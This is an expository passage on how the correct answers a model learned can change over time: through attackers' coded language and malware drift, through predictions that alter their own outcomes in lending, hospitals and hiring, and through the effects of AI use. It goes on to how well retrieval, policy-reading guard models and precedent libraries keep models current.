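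An input usually keeps its old meaning when an adversary gives it a new one. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 19 English words, such as "snowflake", that have become insults while keeping their neutral senses. Blocking "snowflake" would remove posts about the weather, and allowing it would let the insults through, so a moderation system has to use the surrounding text to decide.

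Language models can also make the opposite mistake and read today's meaning into old text. Franzese and colleagues note that models tend to treat words that are offensive now as if they had always been offensive. To avoid this, the team hid the words and showed the model only their dictionary definitions.

In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues asked three recent models whether each of 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky contained coded language. 45% of the posts did. The table shows the models' accuracy with a basic prompt and with a prompt that also described 11 ways of encoding a meaning.

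| Model | Basic prompt | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% |

Always answering "no" would have scored 55%, so the models clearly recognised a lot. But GPT-5.4 had the most trouble with posts that used familiar words and signs with new meanings. It found 56% of these posts with the basic prompt and 71% with the descriptions, the lowest figure for any of the 11 types. For posts with respelled words, the figures were 80% and 94%.

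In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) simulated slang that no model could have learned in training. They took 80 posts about opioids and 80 other posts containing the same slang terms in their ordinary senses, and replaced each term with the name of a Pokémon character. Four models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could often recognize an opioid post from the rest of its text. They found 59% of the opioid posts on average, and 98% of the posts they flagged were about opioids.

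Coded language is also rare in some places, which makes detection harder. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), Wan, Li and Huang studied Chinese reviews on Google Maps that hide complaints behind puns, and found coded language in only 19 of 5,391 restaurant reviews, or 0.35%. In their larger dataset, 12% of reviews were coded. The best model found 79% of the coded reviews, and 77% of the reviews it flagged were coded. If that result covers the whole dataset, the model wrongly flagged about 3% of ordinary reviews. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 0.35%, only about 8% of flagged reviews would be coded.

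Users don't always replace a codeword once moderators recognise it. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found coded terms in at least 11% of potentially harmful videos recommended to teenagers on two Chinese platforms, and described the terms as stable and widely understood. A list of known terms can stay useful for some time in such a community.

People who aren't attackers also use coded language. Diners may use it because they fear retaliation for a bad review, and members of vulnerable groups use it to discuss sensitive subjects. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines slurs that the people they target have reclaimed. The same words can be hostile or friendly depending on the writer's relationship to the group, which the text often doesn't reveal. Fixed policies and definitions supplied in a prompt also can't adapt as meanings change.

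### Testing detectors in time order

Malware researchers have studied this kind of decay for longer than language model developers. Their main lesson is that a random split between training and test data hides it. Malware comes in families of related programs, and a random split puts some members of almost every family in the training data. But after release, a detector has to classify families that did not exist when it was trained.

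*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) evaluated two well-known malware detectors using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malware. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of malware a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. When the training and test sets both contained a random mix of dates, the detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

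They also found that if the malware and the harmless apps in a dataset come from different periods, a detector can score well just by learning to tell old apps from new ones. An extended study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even regularly retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, compared ways of keeping a detector current. They trained it on one month of Windows files from a 2017–2018 collection and tested it on each later month. The average F1 score, at a false alarm rate of 1%, depended on the source of the new labels:

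| Monthly update | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3 |
| Experts label every new file | 91.4 |
| Experts label a well-chosen 10% | about 90 |
| Experts label a random 10% | 86.5 |
| The detector labels new files itself | 55 to 61 |

Experts can therefore skip about 90% of the labelling work with little loss. Letting the detector label its own training data was worse than not retraining it, because its mistakes became training examples. This fits the earlier result that unlabelled data cannot show whether the correct answers have changed. But correct malware labels often arrive late, as *ADAPT* points out, so even a well-funded team will sometimes be using an outdated detector.

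A falling score does not show that P(y|x) has changed, because new kinds of program could also lower it. Minnei and colleagues therefore checked whether individual features of a file were still associated with the same verdict. They took the share of features whose association had held and subtracted the share whose association had appeared, disappeared or reversed. The result correlated with the F1 score, at 0.72 on the Windows files and 0.58 on Android apps. This suggests that the meaning of the features was changing but does not prove it, because a single feature's association can also shift when the mix of programs changes, and the Windows collection used different sampling methods in its two years.

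Language models may resist this decay better, but tests so far are inconclusive. *Moirae* (2026) compared detectors trained on Android apps from 2011 to 2016 with a system of language model agents that had no such training. One of these detectors fell from 92% accuracy on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021, while the agents stayed between about 87% and 92%. In *Trident* (2026), Saul, Chia and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write detection rules based on what malware does when it runs. A conventional detector's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year, while a system combining that detector with the rules and the model's own verdicts stayed at 0.975.

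The malware in that test dates from 2019 and 2020, but Gemini 3's training data extend to January 2025, so they could include descriptions of the later attacks. Time-ordered testing is supposed to rule out this kind of future knowledge. Saul and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with malware from 2026, and the rules detected 93.9% of it, almost the same share as before. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the results. But the rules were also based on samples from 2026, so the check does not show how well they would detect later malware.

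### Why past drift says little about the next attack

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) explains that adversarial drift, unlike natural drift, depends on the deployed classifier, because attackers learn how the classifier behaves before they try to get past it. The attackers always aim to make the classifier fail, whereas natural drift may affect inputs that the system handles well.

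Attackers' ability to adapt undermines forecasts based on old records. Suppose that for ten years the share of phishing messages with polished prose stayed between 4% and 6%. No filter relied on polish during those years, so attackers had no reason to change it. If a developer concludes that the share never moves by more than two points a year and builds a filter around it, attackers then have a reason to change their prose, and the share could go to 90%.

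Average error is also a poor guide to how a filter will perform against attackers. A filter might miss 1% of phishing in most styles but 60% in one unusual style that accounts for 1% of phishing. Its overall miss rate would be about 1.6%. If every attacker adopted the unusual style, the overall rate would rise to 60%, even though the filter's miss rate for each style hadn't changed. Natural drift is unlikely to move all phishing to that style, but attackers look for styles that the filter misses.

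Adversaries can also choose when to change their tactics. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a defender who waits to measure drift before reacting always lags behind the attacker. A long quiet period may mean only that nobody has yet had enough reason to attack. Past data alone is therefore not enough to justify the limit on drift rate that some guarantees, discussed later, assume.

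### What attackers cannot easily change

The main reply is that attackers are limited in what they can send. Michel and colleagues point out that a disguised attack must still achieve its purpose. A phishing email has to get its reader to do something, and malware that steals files has to read them. Defenders can therefore build detectors on features that are hard to change without weakening the attack.

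Suppose that 10% of messages are phishing, and that 95% of phishing messages and 2% of honest ones ask the reader to log in or pay. A message with such a request has an 84% chance of being phishing. If attackers can reduce the 95% only to 80% before their campaigns stop being profitable, that chance falls only to 82%. A filter based on the request would miss 20% of phishing messages instead of 5%, but the extra messages it missed would presumably trick fewer people.

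The results on malware partly support this reply. Saul and colleagues argue that their rules lasted because inventing a new way of doing harm is harder than changing a file's size or adding meaningless code. In the last month of their test, the conventional detector missed 27% of malware from families that were not in the training data, while the rules, with the language model deciding uncertain cases, missed 17%. But the rules work only if the harmful behaviour is observed during testing. Some malware detects that it is running in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and does nothing harmful there, since it only needs to act on the victim's computer.

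The reply is weaker for coded language, because inventing a new codeword takes almost no effort. The remaining constraint is that the intended readers must understand it. Whatever helps them understand it, such as the rest of the post or the group's habits, may also serve as evidence for a moderator. A small group that agrees on a code in private leaves much less such evidence.

A limit on attackers also doesn't stop honest behaviour from changing. If banks and shops began to ask for a login in 10% of honest messages instead of 2%, the probability that a message with such a request is phishing would fall from 84% to 51%, even if attackers changed nothing. In the tests in *CyberCane*, changes in legitimate mail, rather than better-written phishing, pushed false alarms above the intended limit.

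## What happens when an AI system changes the world it is judged in?

Using an AI system can also change the correct answers, even without an attacker. Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. The applicant's income and credit history are the same as before, but the bank's use of the model has raised the chance of default, so P(y|x) has changed.

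### Retraining on the model's own effects

Ordinary learning theory assumes that the data come from one distribution, whichever model the developer chooses. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. They judge the model by its performative risk:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

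A test before release measures the new model's loss on data produced under the old model. That loss can differ from the new model's loss after release, even if the test data are recent, plentiful and correctly labelled.

Suppose an app forecasts attendance at a street market, and people like crowds. With no forecast, 10,000 people come, and every 1,000 people in the forecast attract another 500. If the app forecasts θ thousand people, average attendance is 10 + 0.5θ thousand. After each release, the developer retrains the app on the latest attendance figures.

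| Release | Forecast | Average in the test data | Average after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 19.375 |

Every forecast matches its test data but is too low after release. The error halves with each new forecast, and the forecasts approach 20, where the forecast equals the attendance it produces. A model that forecasts 20 is performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the distribution it creates, so retraining returns the same model.

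Retraining doesn't always settle down. If every 1,000 people in the forecast attracted another 1,500, the forecasts would go from 10 to 25, 47.5 and 81.25, and keep growing until the town ran out of people. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for convergence that uses three numbers:

- **ε, the sensitivity of the map,** limits how far the distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit.
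- **γ, the strong convexity of the loss,** is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A larger γ holds the best model more firmly in place.
- **β, the smoothness of the loss,** limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if

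ε < γ/β

For squared error in the market example, γ and β are equal, so the sensitivity must be below 1. It is 0.5 in the table and 1.5 in the version that diverges. The condition also covers forecasts that discourage people from coming. If every 1,000 people in the forecast kept 500 away, successive forecasts would alternate above and below 6.67 and converge on it.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. This matters for large models, because a neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the distribution depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. That seems more realistic, since two networks with very different weights can give users the same answers.

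### Stable models and optimal models

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of the available models. In the market example, the stable forecast of 20 is also optimal if the forecast doesn't affect how much attendance varies around its average. Stable and optimal models differ when a model can reduce its errors by making outcomes more predictable.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. For one kind of input, the coin would land heads 60% of the time without the model's influence, and each percentage point the model predicts above 50% raises the true chance of heads by a quarter of a point. For the other kind of input, heads and tails swap roles. The stable model predicts 63.3%, which is exactly how often heads then comes up. The optimal model predicts 70%, although heads comes up only 65% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.230, against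 0.232 for the stable model, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

If the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too fast with the data, the stable and optimal models are close together whenever the sensitivity is low. But a stable model is much easier to identify. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking for stability requires only the data that one model produces, whereas checking for optimality requires knowing how the world would respond to every other model.

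Neither property makes the outcome desirable. Performative risk measures prediction errors, not defaults, so a bank could predict defaults perfectly while charging interest rates that cause many of them.

### Learning from people who react

A developer usually sees only a sample of the people a model will affect, and the sample may react to the model too. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) proved bounds on how much worse a model can do on the whole population than on such a sample. The bounds depend on the share of the sample that reacts. As the sample grows, the basic bound shrinks to zero only if that share also shrinks to zero.

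They illustrated this with German employment records. Job centres may use a model to decide who gets job training, which changes who finds work. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 had a change in their records within 14 days. Treating these changes as reactions to a model, the team calculated with 95% confidence that the model's loss on the population would exceed its training loss by at most 0.30. Sampling accounted for 0.01 of this and the reactions for 0.29, so collecting more data would barely lower the bound if the same share reacted. The bound is loose, since always guessing 50% gives a loss of only 0.69 on this scale. The records did not include real predictions, so the example illustrates the calculation without measuring how people respond to a job centre's model.

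Rodemann and colleagues describe a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. When a job centre helps more people, its records become a less reliable guide to the people it has not yet helped. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted and everyone else does the opposite. For instance, drivers testing a navigation app might follow its advice while other drivers go against it.

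The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine both sources:

distribution at time t = (1 − α) × D(θ) + α × P_t

P_t is an outside distribution that the model does not affect, and α is its share, which may also vary over time. The outside part dampens the feedback, so retraining keeps up under a weaker condition, ε < γ / ((1 − α)β), with α at its lowest value. Here β measures only how the slope of the loss responds to the data. If half of the market's visitors ignored the forecast, the sensitivity of 1.5 would fall to 0.75, and the forecasts would converge.

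But the stable model can now move. Suppose half of the average follows 10 + 1.5θ and the other half is an outside number b. The stable forecast is then 20 + 2b, so when b rises by 1, the forecast rises by 2, because each correction attracts more people. Lee and Zrnic show that the total extra loss from retraining is limited by the distance to the first stable model plus the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining therefore works well if outside conditions change slowly and may work badly if they change sharply and often.

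### Clinical predictions that change the outcome

In medicine, people often make predictions in order to change the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two kinds of hospital model. A readmission model flags patients who are likely to return soon after discharge, so that staff can prevent it. If they succeed, the prediction turns out to be wrong. A mortality model may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient who is expected to die, which can make the prediction come true.

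Suppose patients with a certain record have a 40% chance of readmission, and a hospital arranges follow-up visits for anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The visits halve the risk, so only 20% of these patients return, and the model seems to have overestimated. After retraining, it predicts 20%, so the visits stop and 40% return. The next retraining starts the cycle again. No stable model exists, because a tiny change in the prediction around 30% causes a large change in the outcome.

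The hospital could instead add the follow-up visit to the input. The risk is then 40% without a visit and 20% with one, and neither figure changes when the hospital changes its policy. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest the same remedy for the bank, which could predict the risk of default at each interest rate. The remedy requires overlap, meaning records of similar patients both with and without a visit. If every high-risk patient gets a visit, the new records won't include any high-risk patients without one. The remedy also doesn't stop customers from changing their payment habits to get a better score, a problem Kehrenberg and colleagues consider harder to fix.

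Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to notice. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a lower chance for people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they no longer get ECMO. Their survival may then get worse, which seems to confirm the prediction. If ECMO later improves enough to save many of them, the hospital's own data will not show it.

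Keeping the model out of treatment decisions may not be enough to prevent this. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a doctor may act on a prediction just by telling the family what to expect, and that the family may then consider the prediction when thinking about the patient's wishes.

Monitoring accuracy can mislead in both cases. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived, with ties counting as half. If 60 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients would die without the model, the measure is 71%. If doctors withhold treatment from the high-risk group and 80 of them die, it rises to 80%. If doctors give that group extra care and only 30 die, it falls to 57%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically when a harmful model can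 still perform well after deployment, and finds that a decline in this kind of accuracy may be a sign of benefit. To find out whether a model helps, a hospital has to compare patient outcomes with and without it.

### What a good cover letter used to indicate

Widespread AI use can also change what an input indicates to other people and systems. The previous section described attackers who learn to write well to get past filters. Job applicants who use AI can have a similar effect without trying to deceive anyone.

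Freelancer.com is a website where people apply for short online jobs. On 19 April 2023, it gave some paying members a button that generates a cover letter from the job description. Employers couldn't see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications for 114,244 jobs from the three months before the launch and the five months after. They measured how well a letter was tailored to the job by comparing its important words with those in the advertisement.

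Access to the tool made letters more tailored, especially for people who used to write generic ones. Before the launch, applicants with better-tailored letters were more likely to get a callback, which on this site means a private message from the employer. After the launch, that association was 52% weaker, and the association between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers relied more on applicants' past work instead, and the association between callbacks and the site's reputation score became 22% stronger.

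The value of tailoring also fell for people who had not used the tool. The association between tailoring and callbacks dropped by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. Some of those other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool launched. For the same reason, this before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall was due to the site's own tool. The comparison also measures employers' choices, not applicants' ability.

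*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) comes closer to measuring ability. Its data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on the same site between 2021 and 2024. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score a large share of the applications from 0 to 18, mostly on how specifically each one addressed the job. Before ChatGPT, each extra point went with an increase of 1.7 percentage points in the share of hired workers who finished the job with a five-star rating. After March 2024, the estimated increase was zero, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point.

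They attribute the change to the effort behind a letter. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on a job post and their reply got higher scores and also tended to do the work better. Letters written with the site's tool tended to score higher when applicants spent less time. The later estimate is based on only 1,659 hired workers, and nobody can observe how rejected applicants would have done. Still, the change is much larger than the margin of error.

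A screening model trained on applications from 2021 would therefore face concept shift in 2024. It would still treat a specific, detailed letter as a sign of a good worker.

Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often, if applications no longer revealed anything about ability. These figures are the study's best known, but they are less direct evidence because they come from a simulated market based on data from before ChatGPT. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages in the first months, although employers could have hired different people without changing those measures.

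In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026), Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright use a model to show that applicants' access to AI can either increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes in screening. AI might reduce mistakes, for instance, if it helped able people who write badly describe their skills. Employers can also look for other evidence. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest.

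The writing tool and the screening model are separate systems here, so the screener's developer would classify the change as external. A company whose model both writes and screens applications would have caused part of the change itself.

### Complex writing in scientific papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found a related change in research. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from three repositories. To detect AI use, they compared the words in each abstract with those in older human-written abstracts and in versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They measured writing complexity by word and sentence length, and used later publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a sign of quality.

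Among papers without signs of AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, while among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to be. The pattern held in all three repositories and in the review scores of 7,243 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, including rejected papers.

This reversal is a difference between two groups of papers, not a change in all papers over time. Within each group, complex writing might be a stable sign of quality, but readers usually don't know which group a paper belongs to. Suppose that 40% of plainly written papers deserve publication, compared with 50% of complex human-written papers and 30% of complex AI-assisted ones. Once AI-assisted papers make up 60% of the complex ones, only 38% of complex papers deserve publication, so complexity has become a slightly bad sign overall.

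The number of such papers may grow quickly. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers posted 36% to 60% more papers after they began using AI, depending on the repository. They do not claim that AI caused the increase. Researchers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have differed in other ways. The detector probably misses AI-generated text that people edited heavily. The data also end in June 2024, before more advanced reasoning models arrived.

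### Agents within a task and across deployments

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as booking travel, often over many steps. These actions change the world, but most of the changes do not cause concept shift. Suppose an agent books seat 14C on a train. The correct answer to "Is 14C free?" changes from yes to no. If the agent can see its booking or the updated seating plan, the input has changed too. The rule that a booked seat is not free stays the same.

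Reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from the results of their actions, treats it as normal for a system to change the world it is judged in. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that fixed rules determine how the next state depends on the current state and the action. For example, a developer can test an agent on a simulated booking site that updates after each step. The agent may still go wrong if it loses track of what it has done, or if another customer takes the seat it is booking before the page refreshes. In both cases, part of the state is missing from the agent's input.

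An agent usually cannot see the effects of deployment across many tasks and users. When it works on one booking, it sees the seating plan but not how airlines, shops and other users have responded to millions of similar agents. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that performative prediction is a special case of a Markov decision process, in which the action is releasing a model.

A navigation system is one of Kehrenberg and colleagues' examples. Suppose 2,000 drivers are about to leave a concert. The main road always takes 30 minutes, and a side road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. In a trial with 100 drivers, the system correctly recommends the side road, which takes 21 minutes. After a full release, it gives all 2,000 drivers the same advice, and the side road takes 40 minutes. The correct response has changed, even though each driver's phone sent the same request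 as in the trial.

The trial contains no cases with 2,000 users, so adding the number of users to the input would not make it a better guide. Any test that runs agents one at a time, or gives a new model to 1% of users, has the same limit, because it measures how well the model works while few people use it.

Shopping or booking agents could have similar effects. If many agents learned to reserve several restaurant tables and cancel all but one, restaurants might start to charge for cancellations. An agent would face concept shift if the fee were hidden in the terms and the page it saw looked the same as before. If the agent saw the fee, its input would have changed too. AI influence on social norms also builds up across users, whereas a rule that someone else changes during a task may have nothing to do with the agent.

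There is little direct evidence that agents cause such shifts. The studies of cover letters and preprints concern text that people chose to submit, and the clinical studies concern predictions that doctors act on. These studies make it plausible that agents could change what counts as a correct action, but they don't show how often or how quickly this happens. Agents might have stronger effects than people, because copies of one model may all make the same choice at once. They might also adapt better, because they can check current prices and availability before each action.

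A developer could measure the effect by releasing an agent in some cities before others and tracking the correct action for a fixed set of requests in each. Comparing users with non-users in the same city would not be enough, because non-users can be affected too. On Freelancer.com, well-tailored letters lost value even for applicants who had not used the tool.

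## Does giving the model current facts and rules solve the problem?

Suppose the government raises sales tax from 20% to 22%, and a shop's chatbot learned the old rate in training. The developer can supply the new rate with each question or change the model's weights. Either way, somebody first has to notice and record the new rate. The two remedies differ in who does this and how soon customers get the right price.

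### The remedies and what they need

A system with search, also called retrieval, turns the question into a query, fetches web pages or company documents, and puts the most relevant passages into the prompt. The developer needn't know that the tax rate has changed, but someone must have published the new rate, and the system must search for it, which chatbots did not do reliably after Maduro's capture. The developer can instead write the date and current rates into the instructions that accompany every question, but this covers only the rules the developer thought to include.

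Moderation systems can also use a policy-reading guard model or a precedent library. A guard model is a separate model that platforms and AI developers often use to check posts, prompts or replies for violations. A conventional guard model learns a policy only from labelled examples, while a policy-reading one receives the policy's text with each post, so the policy's owner can change the verdicts by rewriting the policy. A precedent library stores old posts with their verdicts, finds those most similar to a new post and judges it by a vote of their verdicts. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the stored posts.

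Editing and retraining change the model's weights. Editing makes a small, targeted change so that the model gives a new answer to a particular kind of question. Retraining continues training, or starts it again, on newer data. Like search, retraining can pick up changes the developer never noticed, because recent text already reflects them.

| Remedy | What someone must supply | Who must notice the change | When it takes effect |
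|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A current page that the system can find | The page's author | When the page appears in search results |
| Date and rules in the prompt | The text of the new rule | The developer | At the next question |
| Policy-reading guard model | A revised policy | The policy's owner | At the next post |
| Precedent library | New verdicts on old posts | The policy's owner and the moderators | After relabelling |
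| Editing | The new answer, with prompts that should produce it | The developer | Within seconds, plus time for testing |
| Retraining | A large amount of newer data | The people who wrote or labelled the data | Usually after months |

Giving the model current facts and rules turns concept shift into a question of overlap, as explained earlier. It also relies on the model to follow that context, and researchers have tested how well models do so in medicine, programming and moderation.

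### Revised medical guidelines

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compiled ChronoEvo, a collection of 1,709 changes to recommendations between successive versions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation with evidence from the new guideline and asked for an up-to-date recommendation. GPT-5 then graded whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and fully incorporated the new guidance.

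An answer can reflect a change but leave out part of it. Suppose a guideline used to recommend a drug for all adults and now recommends it only for adults over 65 with healthy kidneys. An answer might mention the new age limit but not the kidney requirement.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
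| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

The gap between recognition and full incorporation was 20.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, and between 26 and 37 points for the 11 open-weight models. Larger models in the same family gave better answers, but the gap did not shrink by a statistically significant amount.

Most of the gap seems to come from faults other than repeating old guidance. About 41% of Qwen3-4B's answers did not fully incorporate the change, but only 5.9% kept outdated content and 4.5% mixed old and new. At least roughly three-quarters of the incomplete answers therefore had some other fault, such as a missing condition. Models also did worse when the new recommendation was long. Because every item in ChronoEvo is a revision, the results don't measure how often the same models would omit details from a guideline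 that had never changed.

Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence helped a little. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully incorporated the new evidence barely changed, which also suggests that leaving out new evidence is a larger problem than repeating outdated content.

For patients, the clinical correctness column matters most. GPT-5.6 Sol was clinically wrong on 8.4% of the revisions even with the right evidence in the prompt. These errors belong to the part of the earlier error bound that covers cases where the model has adequate context but fails to follow it. Incomplete answers are often harmful too. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those 144 clinically incorrect. The sample deliberately overrepresented some types of case,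 so these rates may not hold for the whole collection. A system used in a hospital would also have to find the right guideline, which Zeng and colleagues did not test.

### Changed programming interfaces

An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions and arguments through which a program uses a library. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models information about 270 API changes in popular Python libraries and asked for code that used the new version. The models' training data ended before these versions came out, so the information in the prompt could conflict with what the models had learned in training.

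With only a short description of the change, the models tried to use the new API in 75% of their programs, and 43% of those programs ran. With the full documentation, the figures rose to 93% and 66%. Multiplying the two averages gives a success rate of roughly 32% with the description and 62% with the documentation. Asking the models to reason and then check their own code raised the share that ran from 66% to about 74%.

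Even in this best condition, 195 of the 2,970 programs ignored the change. Only about 32 of those (16%) used just the old API. The true number that reverted to the old API is probably higher, because Ashik and colleagues counted a program that ignored a changed argument as an omission. Another 781 programs tried the new API but failed, most often because of wrong arguments. These models had more trouble using an unfamiliar function correctly than giving up a familiar one.

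The models had to be old enough not to know the changes, and the strongest was GPT-4o mini, so current models would probably have higher success rates. The advantage of full documentation over a one-line notice may be more likely to hold for current models, since a notice that a function has changed often doesn't contain enough information to use the function.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested a slightly different skill. Each of its 328 problems requires code that works with a particular version of a library, usually one that the model had seen in training. The prompt specifies the version but doesn't state its rules, like giving a chatbot the date but not the tax rate. Leading models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, solved between 48% and 51% of the problems.

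Retrieval raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5%, and the best model reached 59.4%. But the search system found only about half of the relevant documents, so missing context may explain many of the remaining failures. Letting GPT-4.1 see the error message from a simple test and try again raised its score more, to 63.4%. Programmers can use this kind of feedback because outdated code often crashes, but an outdated legal deadline produces no error message.

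### One image, several policies

Content moderation allows a cleaner test because the rules can change while the content stays the same. For example, a policy for medical education might permit a clinical photograph containing nudity, while a policy for a children's site forbids it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark built from 265 images and 28 policies.

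Their main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of prompts with the same image and opposite correct verdicts. A model gets credit only if it is right on both. A model that judged the image and ignored the policy would score zero, even though it would get one verdict in each pair right.

| Model | Accuracy on single verdicts | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6 |
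| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 |

Five other specialised guard models scored between 3 and 11. So a new policy in the prompt would change few verdicts from most guard models on the market. The task is hard partly because every prompt contains seven policies, one for each type of risk, and an image fails if it breaks any of them. Human reviewers agreed with the benchmark's labels 88% to 90% of the time.

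The team trained its own small model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, on matched pairs in which one policy permits an image and another blocks it. They penalised the model unless it gave the image a clearly higher "unsafe" score under the blocking policy. Before this training, the base model had a Policy Shift Score of 4.8, so a low score can reflect a lack of suitable training rather than a limit on what a small model can do.

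The result is weaker on policies that differ from those in the training data. PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy fell from 86.3% on familiar policies to 69.9% on new ones, below Gemini 3 Flash's 78.3%, although its Policy Shift Score stayed higher than Gemini's. A platform that has just rewritten its rules would be using the model on new policies.

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two open-weight models that take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and give a verdict. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool for its own products, which lets it change policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. This reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some launches, so OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs closer review.

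In OpenAI's hardest test, a model had to apply several policies to each text and got credit only if every verdict was right. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model succeeded on 46.3% of the texts and the internal tool on 52.2%. Accuracy on each policy is higher: if there were five policies per text and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% per policy. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. A platform might use such a classifier for stable rules and a policy-reading model for rules that have just changed.

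### Precedents and corrected verdicts

Changing the examples means a model doesn't have to interpret a new policy. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, taken from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network where several of the team work. Moderators sorted the posts into four risk levels. A policy change then gave 10,000 of the unchanged posts a new level.

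For each new post, Lu and colleagues' system writes a structured summary that preserves suspicious phrases, then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. It discards any that are not similar enough and gives the post the most common level among the rest. If none remain, it sends the post to a human. After the policy changed, Lu and colleagues updated the library but did not change the models. Recall, the share of posts at each level that the system identified, averaged 83.9% before the change and 82.8% after. A fine-tuned model's recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%.

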